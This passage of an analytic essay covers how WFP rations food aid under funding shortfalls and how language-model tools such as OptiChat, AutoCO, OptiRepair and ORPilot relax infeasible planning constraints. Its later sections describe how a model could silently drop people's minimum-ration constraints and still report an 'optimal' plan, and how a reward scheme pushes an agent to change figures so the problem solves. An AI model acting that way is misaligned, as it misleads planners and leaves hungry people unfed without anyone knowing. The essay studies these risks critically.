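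Optimus cannot leave E out. Peters and colleagues assume that everyone of a given type, such as adults or small children, gets the same basket and that nobody goes unfed, because it would be unethical to feed only people who are easy to reach. Since R_k is the same at every delivery point, a bad road raises the cost of the whole operation without lowering the ration for people at the end of it. When money runs short, the basket gets worse for everybody. The model also optimises one type's basket at a time and keeps the others fixed, because the planners find it hard to quantify priorities between groups such as refugees and nursing mothers.

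The planners also have a mathematical reason to fix the number of people. The food needed is the number of people times the ration, and a linear program can't multiply two variables. Suppose a warehouse holds one million full rations, enough to feed one million people fully or two million at half rations. The average of those two plans is 1.5 million people at three-quarter rations, which would take 1.125 million full rations, more than the warehouse holds. In a linear program, the average of two possible plans is always possible, so a program that treats the number of people and the ration as separate variables can't be linear.

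The planners get round this by working out a few baskets in advance and listing how many people each would feed at each level of funding, so that a manager can choose between them. They did this for Yemen in late 2015, when WFP was giving in-kind food to three million people a month and aimed to reach five million in 2016. The existing basket would feed four million people for $55 million a month and five million for $70 million. The basket with 80 per cent of the calories, which scored 90 per cent on nutrients, would feed five million for $55 million.

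A test with data from Mali suggests what the equal-basket assumption prevents. The planners let each place receive either the standard basket or cash, whichever made the whole operation cheaper. The monthly cost per person fell by 13 per cent, from $20.22 to $17.65. About 53 per cent of people got cash, and the food they were expected to buy with it averaged 73 per cent on the nutrient score, while everyone else stayed at 100. Cash has advantages that the score leaves out, such as letting people choose their own food. Still, the saving came partly from giving about half the population a worse diet because of where they lived.

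The most welcome use of the model is to find savings before anyone loses food. In Iraq, swapping some foods for others cut the cost of a family parcel by 12 per cent and its energy content by only 3 kcal per person per day. WFP's staff also check the demand figures for errors. When the agency digitised its records for the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, it found enough duplicates to lower the planned number of recipients by 20 per cent.

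### Breadth, depth or both

When the savings run out, country offices turn to WFP's *Considerations for prioritising humanitarian assistance* (2025), which sets out three options. Breadth keeps everyone on the list but gives each person less, by shrinking the ration, shortening the programme or serving communities in turn. Depth provides the full ration only to the people in most severe need. A hybrid gives more to people in greater need and less to the rest, and may drop those who are relatively better off.

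WFP recommends breadth (smaller rations for more people) where most households are about equally badly off, where nobody has good data on who is worse off, or where unequal treatment could inflame a conflict. Depth (fuller rations for fewer people) suits long crises in which some families have found other income. WFP often prefers a hybrid of the two, but it takes time, good data and trained staff.

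Breadth can mean giving each of the five people the same 3.6 units, as an office does when it knows nothing about their circumstances. An office that knows what each person lacks can instead cover the same share of every gap, here 60 per cent.

| Option | A | B | C | D | E | People below 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth, same ration for all | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 | D, E |
| Breadth, 60% of each gap | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6 | D, E |
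| Depth, worst off first | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | B, C |
| Hybrid, everyone to 7 first | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | none |

Giving everyone the same ration is the even split introduced at the start. Covering 60 per cent of each gap is the minimax rule, provided the planner measures a shortfall as a share of what the person originally lacked. Everyone then has 40 per cent of their gap left, and no plan can lower that share for all five people. Prioritising by depth is preemptive priority with a list that runs from E to A. The hybrid in the last row is a two-level floor, though an office could draw its tiers differently. None of WFP's options resembles the headcount rule.

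### The 70 per cent limit

The last column of the table uses WFP's own threshold. A person who eats less than about 1,500 kcal a day, or 70 per cent of the usual requirement of 2,100, runs a significant risk of dying. WFP therefore advises offices not to cut rations so far that people fall below that level, counting the food they get for themselves. A household that can cover 30 per cent of its needs should receive rations that cover at least another 40 per cent.

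Giving each person 60 per cent of what they lack breaks this limit. E, who has nothing of their own, ends at 6, or 60 per cent of the floor, and D ends just short of the limit at 6.8. Everyone's ration is cut by the same proportion, but E is left furthest below the floor. In such a case WFP recommends that the office consider depth or a hybrid. Of the plans in the table, only the hybrid keeps everyone at 7 or above.

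WFP words the limit in two ways in the same document. Its worked example uses 70 per cent of a household's needs, and reaching that level for the five people takes 16 of the 18 units. Elsewhere it uses 70 per cent of the food gap, the part of those needs that a household can't cover itself. Covering 70 per cent of each gap would take 21 units, so even the survival limit would be infeasible. A programmer would need to ask WFP which one it meant before entering the rule in a solver.

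There is also a time limit, which depends on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-step scale on which phase 3 is a crisis, phase 4 an emergency and phase 5 a catastrophe or famine. People in phase 4 should not spend more than three months below the survival level, and people who have been in phase 5 in the past six months should not spend more than one. A stricter passage applies limits of one to three months even to rations exactly at the survival level. If an office can't avoid going below that level, it has to alert WFP's nutrition team to a "significant and high-risk decision". In goal programming terms, the survival level is a soft constraint, and the required alert is the penalty for breaking it.

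### What country offices have done

In 2023 the Bangladesh office kept every Rohingya refugee on food aid but cut the monthly allowance from $12 to $10 in March and to $8 in June. Nearly all the refugees were highly vulnerable, and the office doubted that it could pick out the worst off without many mistakes. It also added fresh food for the most vulnerable and switched to fortified rice. If $12 was just enough for a month's food, $8 covered 67 per cent of it, so a refugee with no other income and no extra food fell slightly below the survival level.

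Ethiopia's office chose depth over breadth, planning to help 3.2 million people in 2024, down from 8 million the year before. Staff first picked areas using food security surveys, then drew up criteria for households, which local committees checked. A family that met a minimum number of criteria was entered in a database and received a QR code to show at the next distribution. A family that fell one criterion short got nothing, as happens with any strict threshold.

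The South Sudan office used a hybrid approach. It dropped counties in IPC phase 3, which excluded two million households. It cut rations to 50 per cent of needs in phase 4 areas and kept them at 70 per cent where phase 5 conditions persisted. It also reduced the number of distributions to between four and eight a year. The guidance presents this as a model of the hybrid approach, but in phase 4 areas it meets the 70 per cent limit only if families can find another 20 per cent of their needs themselves.

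Offices can also decide the order of cuts before they know how bad the year will be. Niger's office wrote plans for full, 80 per cent and 47 per cent funding. Newly displaced people keep a full ration in all three plans because they depend on it entirely, but at 47 per cent the office reaches only 41 per cent of those it meant to. Families in long-running crises drop to a 65 per cent ration for nine months instead of twelve. Niger's plan specifies what to do in a bad year, which a chance constraint leaves undecided.

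When rations run short, an aid office may give priority to preventing a harm other than hunger. In North Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, WFP kept full rations for displaced people living in organised camps and cut them for others, including families hosting displaced people. Its staff had concluded that if camp rations were cut, women would have to leave the camps to look for food and firewood, and would risk kidnapping and sexual violence. A goal program would represent this by giving a unit of missing food a heavier weight in the camps than elsewhere.

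### What the evaluators found

WFP commissioned the research institute GPPi to examine these choices from 2019 to May 2025, and GPPi summarised its findings in *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment* (2026). The evaluators carried out 301 interviews, held group discussions with 423 people, surveyed 91 staff from 52 country offices and studied seven countries closely, two of them remotely. They concluded that WFP generally reaches people who are short of food but has often given them too little to make a difference. When resources ran short, it usually cut rations or shortened programmes, and sometimes also reduced the number of people it helped.

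The evaluators' main evidence is WFP's own distribution records. More than 90 per cent of its general in-kind rations in 2023 did not meet nutritional needs, and in 2024 80 per cent did not. WFP's board summary cites this as a reason to doubt that the aid could improve people's food security. That is a fair inference from the size of the rations, but nobody measured how the same people would have fared if WFP had given fuller rations to fewer people. The evaluators also report that WFP lacks systematic evidence on how its various approaches perform and what they cost. They have a strong case that the rations were too small, but a weaker one that feeding fewer people would have done more good.

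WFP rarely recorded why an office picked one approach over another, so reviewers can't tell whether a given cut followed from a judgment about need, a donor's conditions or habit. The evaluators found that host governments and donors who earmark their money considerably limit the agency's options.

Measuring success by the number of people assisted has also encouraged agencies to give more people less food each. A family counts as assisted whether its box is full or half empty, so an agency can most easily keep its figure up by shrinking the box. Under the headcount rule, a family that stayed below the floor would not count. The food security cluster, a group of aid organisations that WFP leads with the UN's agriculture agency, had the same problem in 2025. WFP (2026) told its board in May that the group had received 36 per cent of the money it asked for but reached 77 per cent of the people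 it aimed to help, partly by cutting rations and distributions.

In its strategic plan for 2026 to 2029, WFP promises to reach fewer people with better aid. The 2027 appeal works out at about $132 a person, up from $118 in 2026. That would fit the promise, although higher food and shipping prices could explain some or all of the rise.

The evaluators want WFP to decide whether its purpose is to be the provider of last resort for people in the hardest places or to help the greatest number. The first means paying what it costs to find and reach those people, and the second means following cost-effectiveness. This is the question of E and the bad road on the scale of whole countries. As a partial answer, the evaluators recommend that WFP give more thought to cost when choosing among groups who face equally severe need. That would put severity first and use cost to break ties, so E would still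 come before A however bad the road is, but D would go before E if D were as badly off and easier to reach.

### When the planner misjudges who is hungry

So far the planner has known what each of the five people holds, but aid workers have to estimate it. They make two kinds of mistake. An inclusion error gives aid to someone who doesn't qualify, and an exclusion error denies it to someone who does. Suppose an assessor mixes up two files and records A as having 2 units and D as having 8.

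| Option | Lowest level, files correct | Total shortfall | Lowest level, files swapped | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth, same ration for all | 3.6 (E) | 13.6 | 3.6 (E) | 13.6 |
| Breadth, 60% of each gap | 6 (E) | 12 | 3.2 (D) | 14.8 |
| Depth, worst off first | 4 (C) | 12 | 2 (D) | 18 |
| Hybrid, everyone to 7 first | 7 (B, C, D, E) | 12 | 4 (D) | 15 |

The mix-up affects depth most, because depth sends 8 units to A, who needed 2, and nothing to D. It can't affect the flat ration, which uses no files. Even with the mistake, the hybrid leaves its worst-off person at 4, slightly better than the 3.6 that E gets under the flat ration. One error in five is therefore not enough to make the flat ration better for the worst off, though it does raise the hybrid's total shortfall above the flat ration's. More errors, or an expensive assessment, could make the flat ration better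 for them. The hybrid needs 16 units to bring everyone to 7, so it can spend the equivalent of 2 units on assessment before somebody falls below 7.

How often WFP makes such mistakes is largely unknown because, the evaluators found, it doesn't systematically collect data on either kind of error. Earlier audits had also pointed this out. Of the seven countries they studied, only Jordan's office compared the food security of people who received aid with that of people who didn't. WFP is moving towards a depth approach, the option that relies most on knowing who is worst off, without having that information. Getting it is also becoming more expensive while budgets shrink.

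Some exclusion errors occur because IPC phases usually describe whole areas, so a single label can hide very hungry families in a district that is doing fairly well. In 2025 and 2026, aid organisations "hyper-prioritised" by concentrating on the places where several kinds of need were most severe at once. WFP reports that more than 60 per cent of the people in phase 4 in Haiti live outside those places. They are in a food emergency, but the other needs in their areas aren't severe enough for those areas to be prioritised.

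Local committees can correct some of these mistakes because they know their neighbours. But the evaluators found that some committees had no safeguards against powerful families taking control of the process, and that women sometimes had little real influence on the decisions.

### Sharing, resentment and appeals

People also redistribute food after it arrives. In Yemen, aid workers and others told WFP that its lists took too little account of the custom of sharing food. WFP treats sharing mainly as a threat to depth, since a family that gives away half its ration no longer gets enough. But full sharing would work well for the five people. They hold 20 units and the store adds 18, so if they pooled everything, each would have 7.6, whichever plan the office had followed. That is above the survival level, and pooling would also undo the effect of the swapped files. A would lose a little, which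 the planner could not have required but A might well accept.

Sharing does more harm when the food is a treatment. A supplement meant for one malnourished child may do little good if it is divided into five portions. Forced sharing is also different from voluntary sharing, and WFP asks its offices to consider whether families on the list might share only because their neighbours force them to. If families share anyway, the office has paid for a careful assessment and the result is still close to an equal ration.

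Offices often give smaller rations to more people to avoid resentment between those on the list and those off it. The evidence that this works is thinner than the guidance suggests. It comes mainly from a four-country study, which found that ration cuts themselves had damaged relations. Focus groups in Malawi described more theft, and in Bangladesh relations between the Rohingya and the people living around the camps got worse, even though the cut was equal for every refugee. Focus groups can't separate the effect of a cut from everything else that happened that year, and neither case compares an equal cut with an unequal one.

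The evaluators thought that how an office carries out a rule often matters more than which rule it picks. People they spoke to mostly accepted the idea of helping the hungriest first, but they often didn't know how WFP had drawn up the list, so they doubted it was fair. WFP still restricts this information in several places.

People who think the list is wrong can complain, but a complaint rarely changes anything. By the time it arrives, the office has set the budget, bought the food and signed contracts with its partners, and it has kept little or nothing back for people it missed. Afghanistan's office does keep some back. It monitors food security every month and sets aside part of its plan for areas smaller than a district where hunger is suddenly getting worse. In the example, the hybrid has 2 units left after bringing everyone to 7. The office could hold them until people have had time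 to object to the list, instead of giving them straight to A.

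## How do AI tools choose which constraint to relax?

An aid office can at least ask its staff why they cut one ration and not another, even if nobody wrote the reason down. Since 2023, researchers have built tools that leave part of that choice to a language model, the AI behind chatbots. Language models make mistakes when they solve planning problems unaided, so these tools pair them with a solver. The solver finds the constraints that conflict, and the model explains the conflict, suggests a change or makes one. The developers tested these tools on factories, delivery routes and supply chains, so what follows about the five people is inferred from how the tools work.

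### The user names what may change

*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for people who use an optimisation model but didn't write it. The user uploads the model's code, and a language model describes each part in plain English. If the model is infeasible, the solver returns one irreducible infeasible subset, and the language model explains the conflict and recommends figures to adjust. The user can then ask, for instance, how much the factories' maximum output would have to rise. The tool adds a deviation variable to each figure the user named, and the solver minimises the sum of the changes. In the paper's example, the first factory needs at least 50 more units of capacity.

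The user therefore decides which figures may change, and the sum rule with equal weights determines by how much. Chen and colleagues mention that the weights could differ to reflect how undesirable each change is, but their program doesn't include such weights. If a planner chose the five floors as the figures that may change, the tool would return one set of cuts adding up to 12 and present it as the smallest adjustment that makes a plan possible. The planner wouldn't see the many other sets that add up to 12.

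The tool's recommendations also influence the user before the solver runs. In the 2023 prototype, Chen and colleagues had the model favour figures that are cheap to change in the real world, such as the size of a storage tank, over fixed ones, such as the number of hours in a day. This advice is sensible for a factory, but an agency can cut a promised ration by typing a smaller number, and the cut saves money, so the same advice favours lowering floors over finding more food. The 2025 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that can't reach 99% purity, and says that asking the business partner to accept less is more practical than improving the reaction. The partner can refuse or ask for a lower price, but E can do neither.

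The tool also discourages changes to the figures that multiply a quantity, such as the time a machine needs per item. These are often physical facts, and letting them vary makes the program much slower to solve. The 2023 version recommends against changing them unless the user insists, and the 2025 version warns the user first. But the state of a road also enters the program as one of these figures. Suppose the store holds 30 units, enough for all five people, but half of what is sent to E spoils. The supply limit is then x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + 2x_E ≤ 30, and the store would have to send out 40 units to give everyone enough.

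| What the user allows to change | Smallest total change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supply limit | 10 | The agency finds 10 more units |
| Five floors | 5 | E's floor drops from 10 to 5 |
| Supply limit and floors | 5 | E's floor drops from 10 to 5 |
| Supply limit, floors and the 2 in front of x_E | 1 | The agency repairs the road |

The tool relaxes E's floor because each unit E loses frees two units in the store. In the last row, it chooses to repair the road because it counts the change from 2 to 1 as a single unit, whatever the repair costs. The tool would offer that row only to a user who had asked for it and ignored the warning.

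Chen and colleagues tested the 2025 version on 24 optimisation models, with 172 questions that 29 experts helped to write. On questions about restoring feasibility, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 answered 89.7% correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 53.8% correctly. The experts needed 23 to 55 minutes to describe and diagnose an infeasible model, while the chatbot took less than a minute. When the researchers removed the ready-made functions and let the language model write its own code, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.3% for o3 and to zero for GPT-4.1. Newer models may do better.

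An answer counted as correct if the tool called the same function on the same figures as the experts had. That is a fair test of whether the tool understood the question, but not of whether the change was a good idea. Most of o3's remaining errors were logic errors, such as picking a figure from the model that isn't the one the user meant. In a list of people's minimum rations, that could mean cutting the wrong person's. In the 2023 study, 15 users tried the prototype on infeasible models, and a case counted as fixed once the model had a solution again. Inexperienced users reported fixing 88% of their cases and experienced users 97%.

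Experienced users in that study also reported how long such repairs take by hand. In three quarters of cases they spent 15 to 30 minutes reading and understanding the model, while in more than half the repair itself took under 5 minutes. The chatbot saves most of the reading time, but if the constraints were people's minimums, a planner would also use that time to learn who the people are.

### A score for each constraint

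Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models*, give the language model more to decide. Their method, AutoCO, is for problems with so many hard constraints that a search rarely finds any plan that satisfies them all. Researchers often get round this by loosening some constraints for a while and tightening them again once the search has found a promising region. Experts usually choose which ones to loosen. AutoCO leaves this to a language model, in three steps:

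1. The model lists the constraints in the problem description and scores the importance of each from 0 (negligible) to 1 (critical).
2. It proposes a range for each constraint's relaxation factor. A factor of 1 leaves the constraint as it is, a lower one tightens it, and a higher one lets the plan break it by a limited amount.
3. It combines the scores and ranges into several strategies, each with one factor per constraint. In an example about delivery drones, one strategy multiplies the number of drones by 5 and the battery limit by 2.

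A search program then improves the strategies and the code that uses them by trying them on sample problems. No person has to approve the scores or the ranges.

The tests ran AutoCO with the model DeepSeek-R1 on delivery routes with time windows, the same routes with a fuel limit, and the layout of facilities inside safety zones. A plan's gap is how much worse it is than the best known plan, as a share of the best plan's cost. Without the fuel limit, AutoCO's gap on the routes was 42 to 53%, while the solver Gurobi found the best plan every time. With the fuel limit, Gurobi found no plan for 50 or 100 customers within the time allowed, and AutoCO's gap was zero, which probably means only that no other method found a better plan. Loosening constraints helped. Without it, the gap was about 22% larger on average, and on one layout problem the search succeeded 80% of the time with AutoCO's strategy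 but at most 52% with the original constraints.

In AutoCO, a constraint's importance score multiplies the term that makes the search try new options, so a high score makes the search explore more ways of loosening that constraint. The score looks like a weight in goal programming but does a different job. AutoCO also loosens constraints only temporarily, because it aims to solve the original problem. With 18 units and a need of 30, the original problem has no solution, so the loosening would be permanent, and the scores would help determine who goes short.

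If a model scores the floors at 1 for E, 0.9 for D, 0.8 for C, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A, and a planner uses these scores in the weighted sum rule, E and D reach 10 and the others get nothing. If the model is asked again and swaps the scores of C and D, C reaches 10 and D ends at 4. Changing two scores by 0.1 each moves 6 units of food. Liu and colleagues warn that uneven reasoning by the model could make its strategies unstable.

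With the bad road, delivering one unit to E uses two units from the store. E's score of 1 is then worth only 0.5 per unit of supply, less than even A's 0.6, so under the original scores B, C and D reach 10 and E gets nothing. Scores cannot go above 1, so E would come first only if everyone else scored below 0.5.

The score may not measure need. The model is prompted to consider how each constraint affects the objective. If the objective is delivery cost, E's floor affects it most because the road to E is bad, so E could score highest for being expensive to reach.

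The closest thing to a person's floor in these tests is the time window a customer was promised. The scoring formula adds up every customer's lateness, as the sum rule does, which is probably good enough for parcels. Liu and colleagues call for human oversight of such systems in practice and recommend ethical review before high-stakes uses, such as allocating resources in critical infrastructure, which can have serious consequences for society.

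### Agents that make the repair themselves

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) also leaves out the user. Its agent, a language model that acts in steps and sees the result of each, receives an infeasible optimization model and a description of what that model should do. The agent can use the solver to find the conflicting constraints, then relax or drop a constraint or change a number. It has 20 steps to make the optimization model solvable. Five checks drawn from inventory theory then test whether the plan makes sense for a supply chain.

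A program created 976 test problems by inserting one of ten types of error, such as overstated demand or too little capacity, into supply-chain models. On 284 of these problems, 22 general-purpose AI models restored feasibility in 27.6% of cases on average, and the best did so in about 54%. Roughly a quarter of those repairs then failed further checks. Two small models trained for the task restored feasibility in 97.2% of cases and also passed the checks in 80 to 82% of all cases.

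These results show that models can learn to find planted errors, but every test problem had a correct repair, unlike a real shortage. The reward scheme gives an agent 150 points for a sound repair, 75 for one that fails the checks and −50 for leaving the model infeasible. This makes sense when a repair always exists, but in the example of the store with 18 units, an agent would lose points for correctly reporting that 18 units fall short of the 30 required.

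The easiest repair would be to change the 18 to 30. Correcting the capacity figure is the right answer for the benchmark's capacity errors, and the paper illustrates an agent doing it in one step. The solver would then return a plan that gives A, B, C, D and E their full 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. If staff followed that plan in order, the store would run out with D 2 units short and E would get nothing, so the order of the queue would have become the relaxation rule without anyone choosing it.

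In training, the agent also loses points for changing a constraint outside the conflict that the solver reported. This discourages repairs that hide the real error. But the solver reports only one of the conflicts. If it reports C, D and E, the agent has a reason to cut one of their floors and leave A's and B's alone.

A repair routine can also change the weights as it goes. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses Feasibility Jump, which minimises the weighted sum of all violations by changing one variable at a time. When no single change helps, it raises the weights of the constraints that are still violated. If a solution exists, this helps the search find it. With 18 units no solution exists, so the weight would rise on the minimum of whoever is short at the moment, and the shortage might pass from person to person until someone stopped the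 program.

### How a floor can disappear

Breaking a floor without telling the user is riskier than listing proposed cuts, because the user can object to cuts they see. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool whose design makes this possible. The tool interviews a business user about a planning problem, collects the data, writes the solver code and runs it. If the solver finds a best plan, a language model summarises it in plain English for the user, who need not know any optimisation. If the solver finds that no plan exists, the tool sends the error back to the language model, asks it to revise the code, and tries again.

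The paper argues that reformulating the problem and trying again works when the code contains a mistake, but not when the user's own requirements conflict. In that case, it says, the tool should tell the user and stop, because no reformulation can help and the tool will use up its attempts and report a failure. The tool will fail this way if every attempt keeps all the requirements. But the paper also notes that the language model can leave out a constraint and still get an "optimal" solution, and that the tool cannot check for this.

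Together, these two points suggest how a floor could disappear. Suppose the solver rejects a program with five floors and 18 units, and the language model, asked to revise it, treats the floors of D and E as a mistake and removes them. If the objective is to minimize delivery cost, the new program sends 12 units to A, B and C and leaves 6 in the store. The solver reports an optimal plan, and the summary gives its cost. The user, who asked for five floors, may never learn that the plan has only three. This is an inference from the design, and the paper doesn't describe such a case.

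Optimization models that solve the wrong problem are common enough to worry about. On IndustryOR, a benchmark of 100 industrial problems, the tool got 75 right with its best language model. On all three benchmarks in the paper, most failures came from programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, so the tool did not try again. The NL4OPT evaluation left out infeasible problems, so its score doesn't measure how the tool handles them.

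The paper proposes two remedies. One is a classifier that tells coding mistakes from real conflicts, followed by an explanation of the conflict in everyday language. The paper claims that no language-model tool offers such explanations yet, but OptiChat does. The other is a second language model that checks the finished plan against the user's description. In early trials, this check did more harm than good because it sometimes rejected correct plans and triggered revisions that could make them wrong.

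A short piece of code can check floors more simply, without a language model. It can keep the original list of floors where the language model can't edit it, add each person's ration to what they hold, and print every shortfall next to the plan. It would catch the missing floors of D and E, and it would also catch the invented 12 units if it compared the total with the store's ledger. But it works only if the original list of floors is correct.

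### Who should set the rule

One view is that designers should decide openly, in advance, what a tool may change, so that the tool doesn't make the choice unnoticed. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platming* (2026) does this strictly for trains passing through a station. A machine-learning model first fixes some of the trains' routes to make the problem smaller. If these guesses make the problem infeasible, the solver finds a minimal conflict, and a second program decides which of the guesses in it to release, while the station's own rules stay fixed.

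For the store, this would let a tool drop its own shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone gets last month's ration, but it could not lower anyone's floor. If no plan worked even without the shortcuts, the tool would have to pass the problem to a person, who would still have to divide the 18 units.

Ao and colleagues also conclude that organisations should write down in advance what a sound plan means in their own field, in a form that a solver can verify. Their second stage is replaceable, so an aid agency could add a check that rejects any plan leaving someone below 7. This rule applies to everyone alike, and people can object to it before a shortage. But its designers can't foresee every month. With 15 units in the store, bringing everyone to 7 is impossible, so the check would reject every plan.

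Others would leave the choice to the official in charge, because the official knows the local situation and has to answer for the result. OptiChat does this by letting the user name what may change. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, also hold that the decision-maker must make the trade-off between efficiency and fairness. They note that with the usual fairness formulas, it is often unclear beforehand which parameter value suits a given case. Their own formula has a single setting from 0 to 1, and they prove that raising it never increases the best total a plan can reach. Their case study is a damaged power grid, where the usual objective is to minimise the total electricity cut off from customers, which is the sum rule applied to power supply.

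The setting works as a lower limit on Jain's fairness index, (Σuᵢ)² / (n·Σuᵢ²), where uᵢ is what person i ends up with and n is the number of people. It equals 1 when everyone has the same. An official could compare the plans for the bad road like this:

| Plan, when a unit for E takes two | Fairness index | Total shortfall | E ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total shortfall | 0.79 | 12 | 0 |
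| Smallest sum of squares | 0.97 | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| Smallest largest shortfall | 0.98 | 18 | 6 |

The index barely changes between the last two rows, although E gets 1.7 more units in the last row. An official who chose by the index alone could miss this difference, so the tool should always show what each person gets.

A third option is to ask the people who will go short. In all the tools described here, the user is a planner, not one of the five. OptiChat could still help them because it answers "why not" questions by adding the alternative as a constraint, solving again and comparing the results. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) also combines conflict-finding with language models to explain why one choice was made over another. Suppose the plan fills A, B and C and gives D 6 units. E could ask why E didn't get 5. The total shortfall is 12 either way, so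 an honest answer would be that the sum rule gives no reason to pass E over. OptiChat answered 78% of such questions correctly with its best model and between 54% and 62% with the others, so E would want to check the answer, which only requires adding up the five shortfalls.

Letting the five vote on the rule itself is harder. If they already know what they hold, A, B and C can outvote the other two and take the 12 units they need. They would have less reason to do so if they voted before knowing who would be worst off, but the agency would then have to hold the vote well before the shortage.

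### When nobody has given a rule

Often a planner asks for a plan that meets every floor, and the tool finds that none exists. The best argument for letting the language model choose which constraint to relax is that a choice has to be made anyway, and the alternative may be a solver's default setting, which involves no judgment about people. A language model can at least recognise from the description that one constraint concerns a hungry person and another a warehouse. If the trucks leave at dawn and nobody in charge can be reached, any reasonable division of the 18 units is better than leaving them in the store.

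But the model's choice may depend on details that have nothing to do with need. When Ao and colleagues added supply-chain knowledge to the instructions, one model's success rate rose by 7.4 percentage points and another's fell by 24.1. They were testing how well the models repaired optimization models, not how they chose between people, but the result is a good reason to check whether the five people get the same plan when someone rewords the request. Also, if a hundred offices used the same tool and it tended to pass over people at the end of bad roads, the same kind of person would go without in all hundred places, whereas a hundred officials would probably not all make the same mistake.

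Urgency doesn't apply to most of these tools either, because the user is already talking to them. OptiChat's users wait less than a minute for an answer, so asking them whose minimum should go unmet would barely delay the plan.
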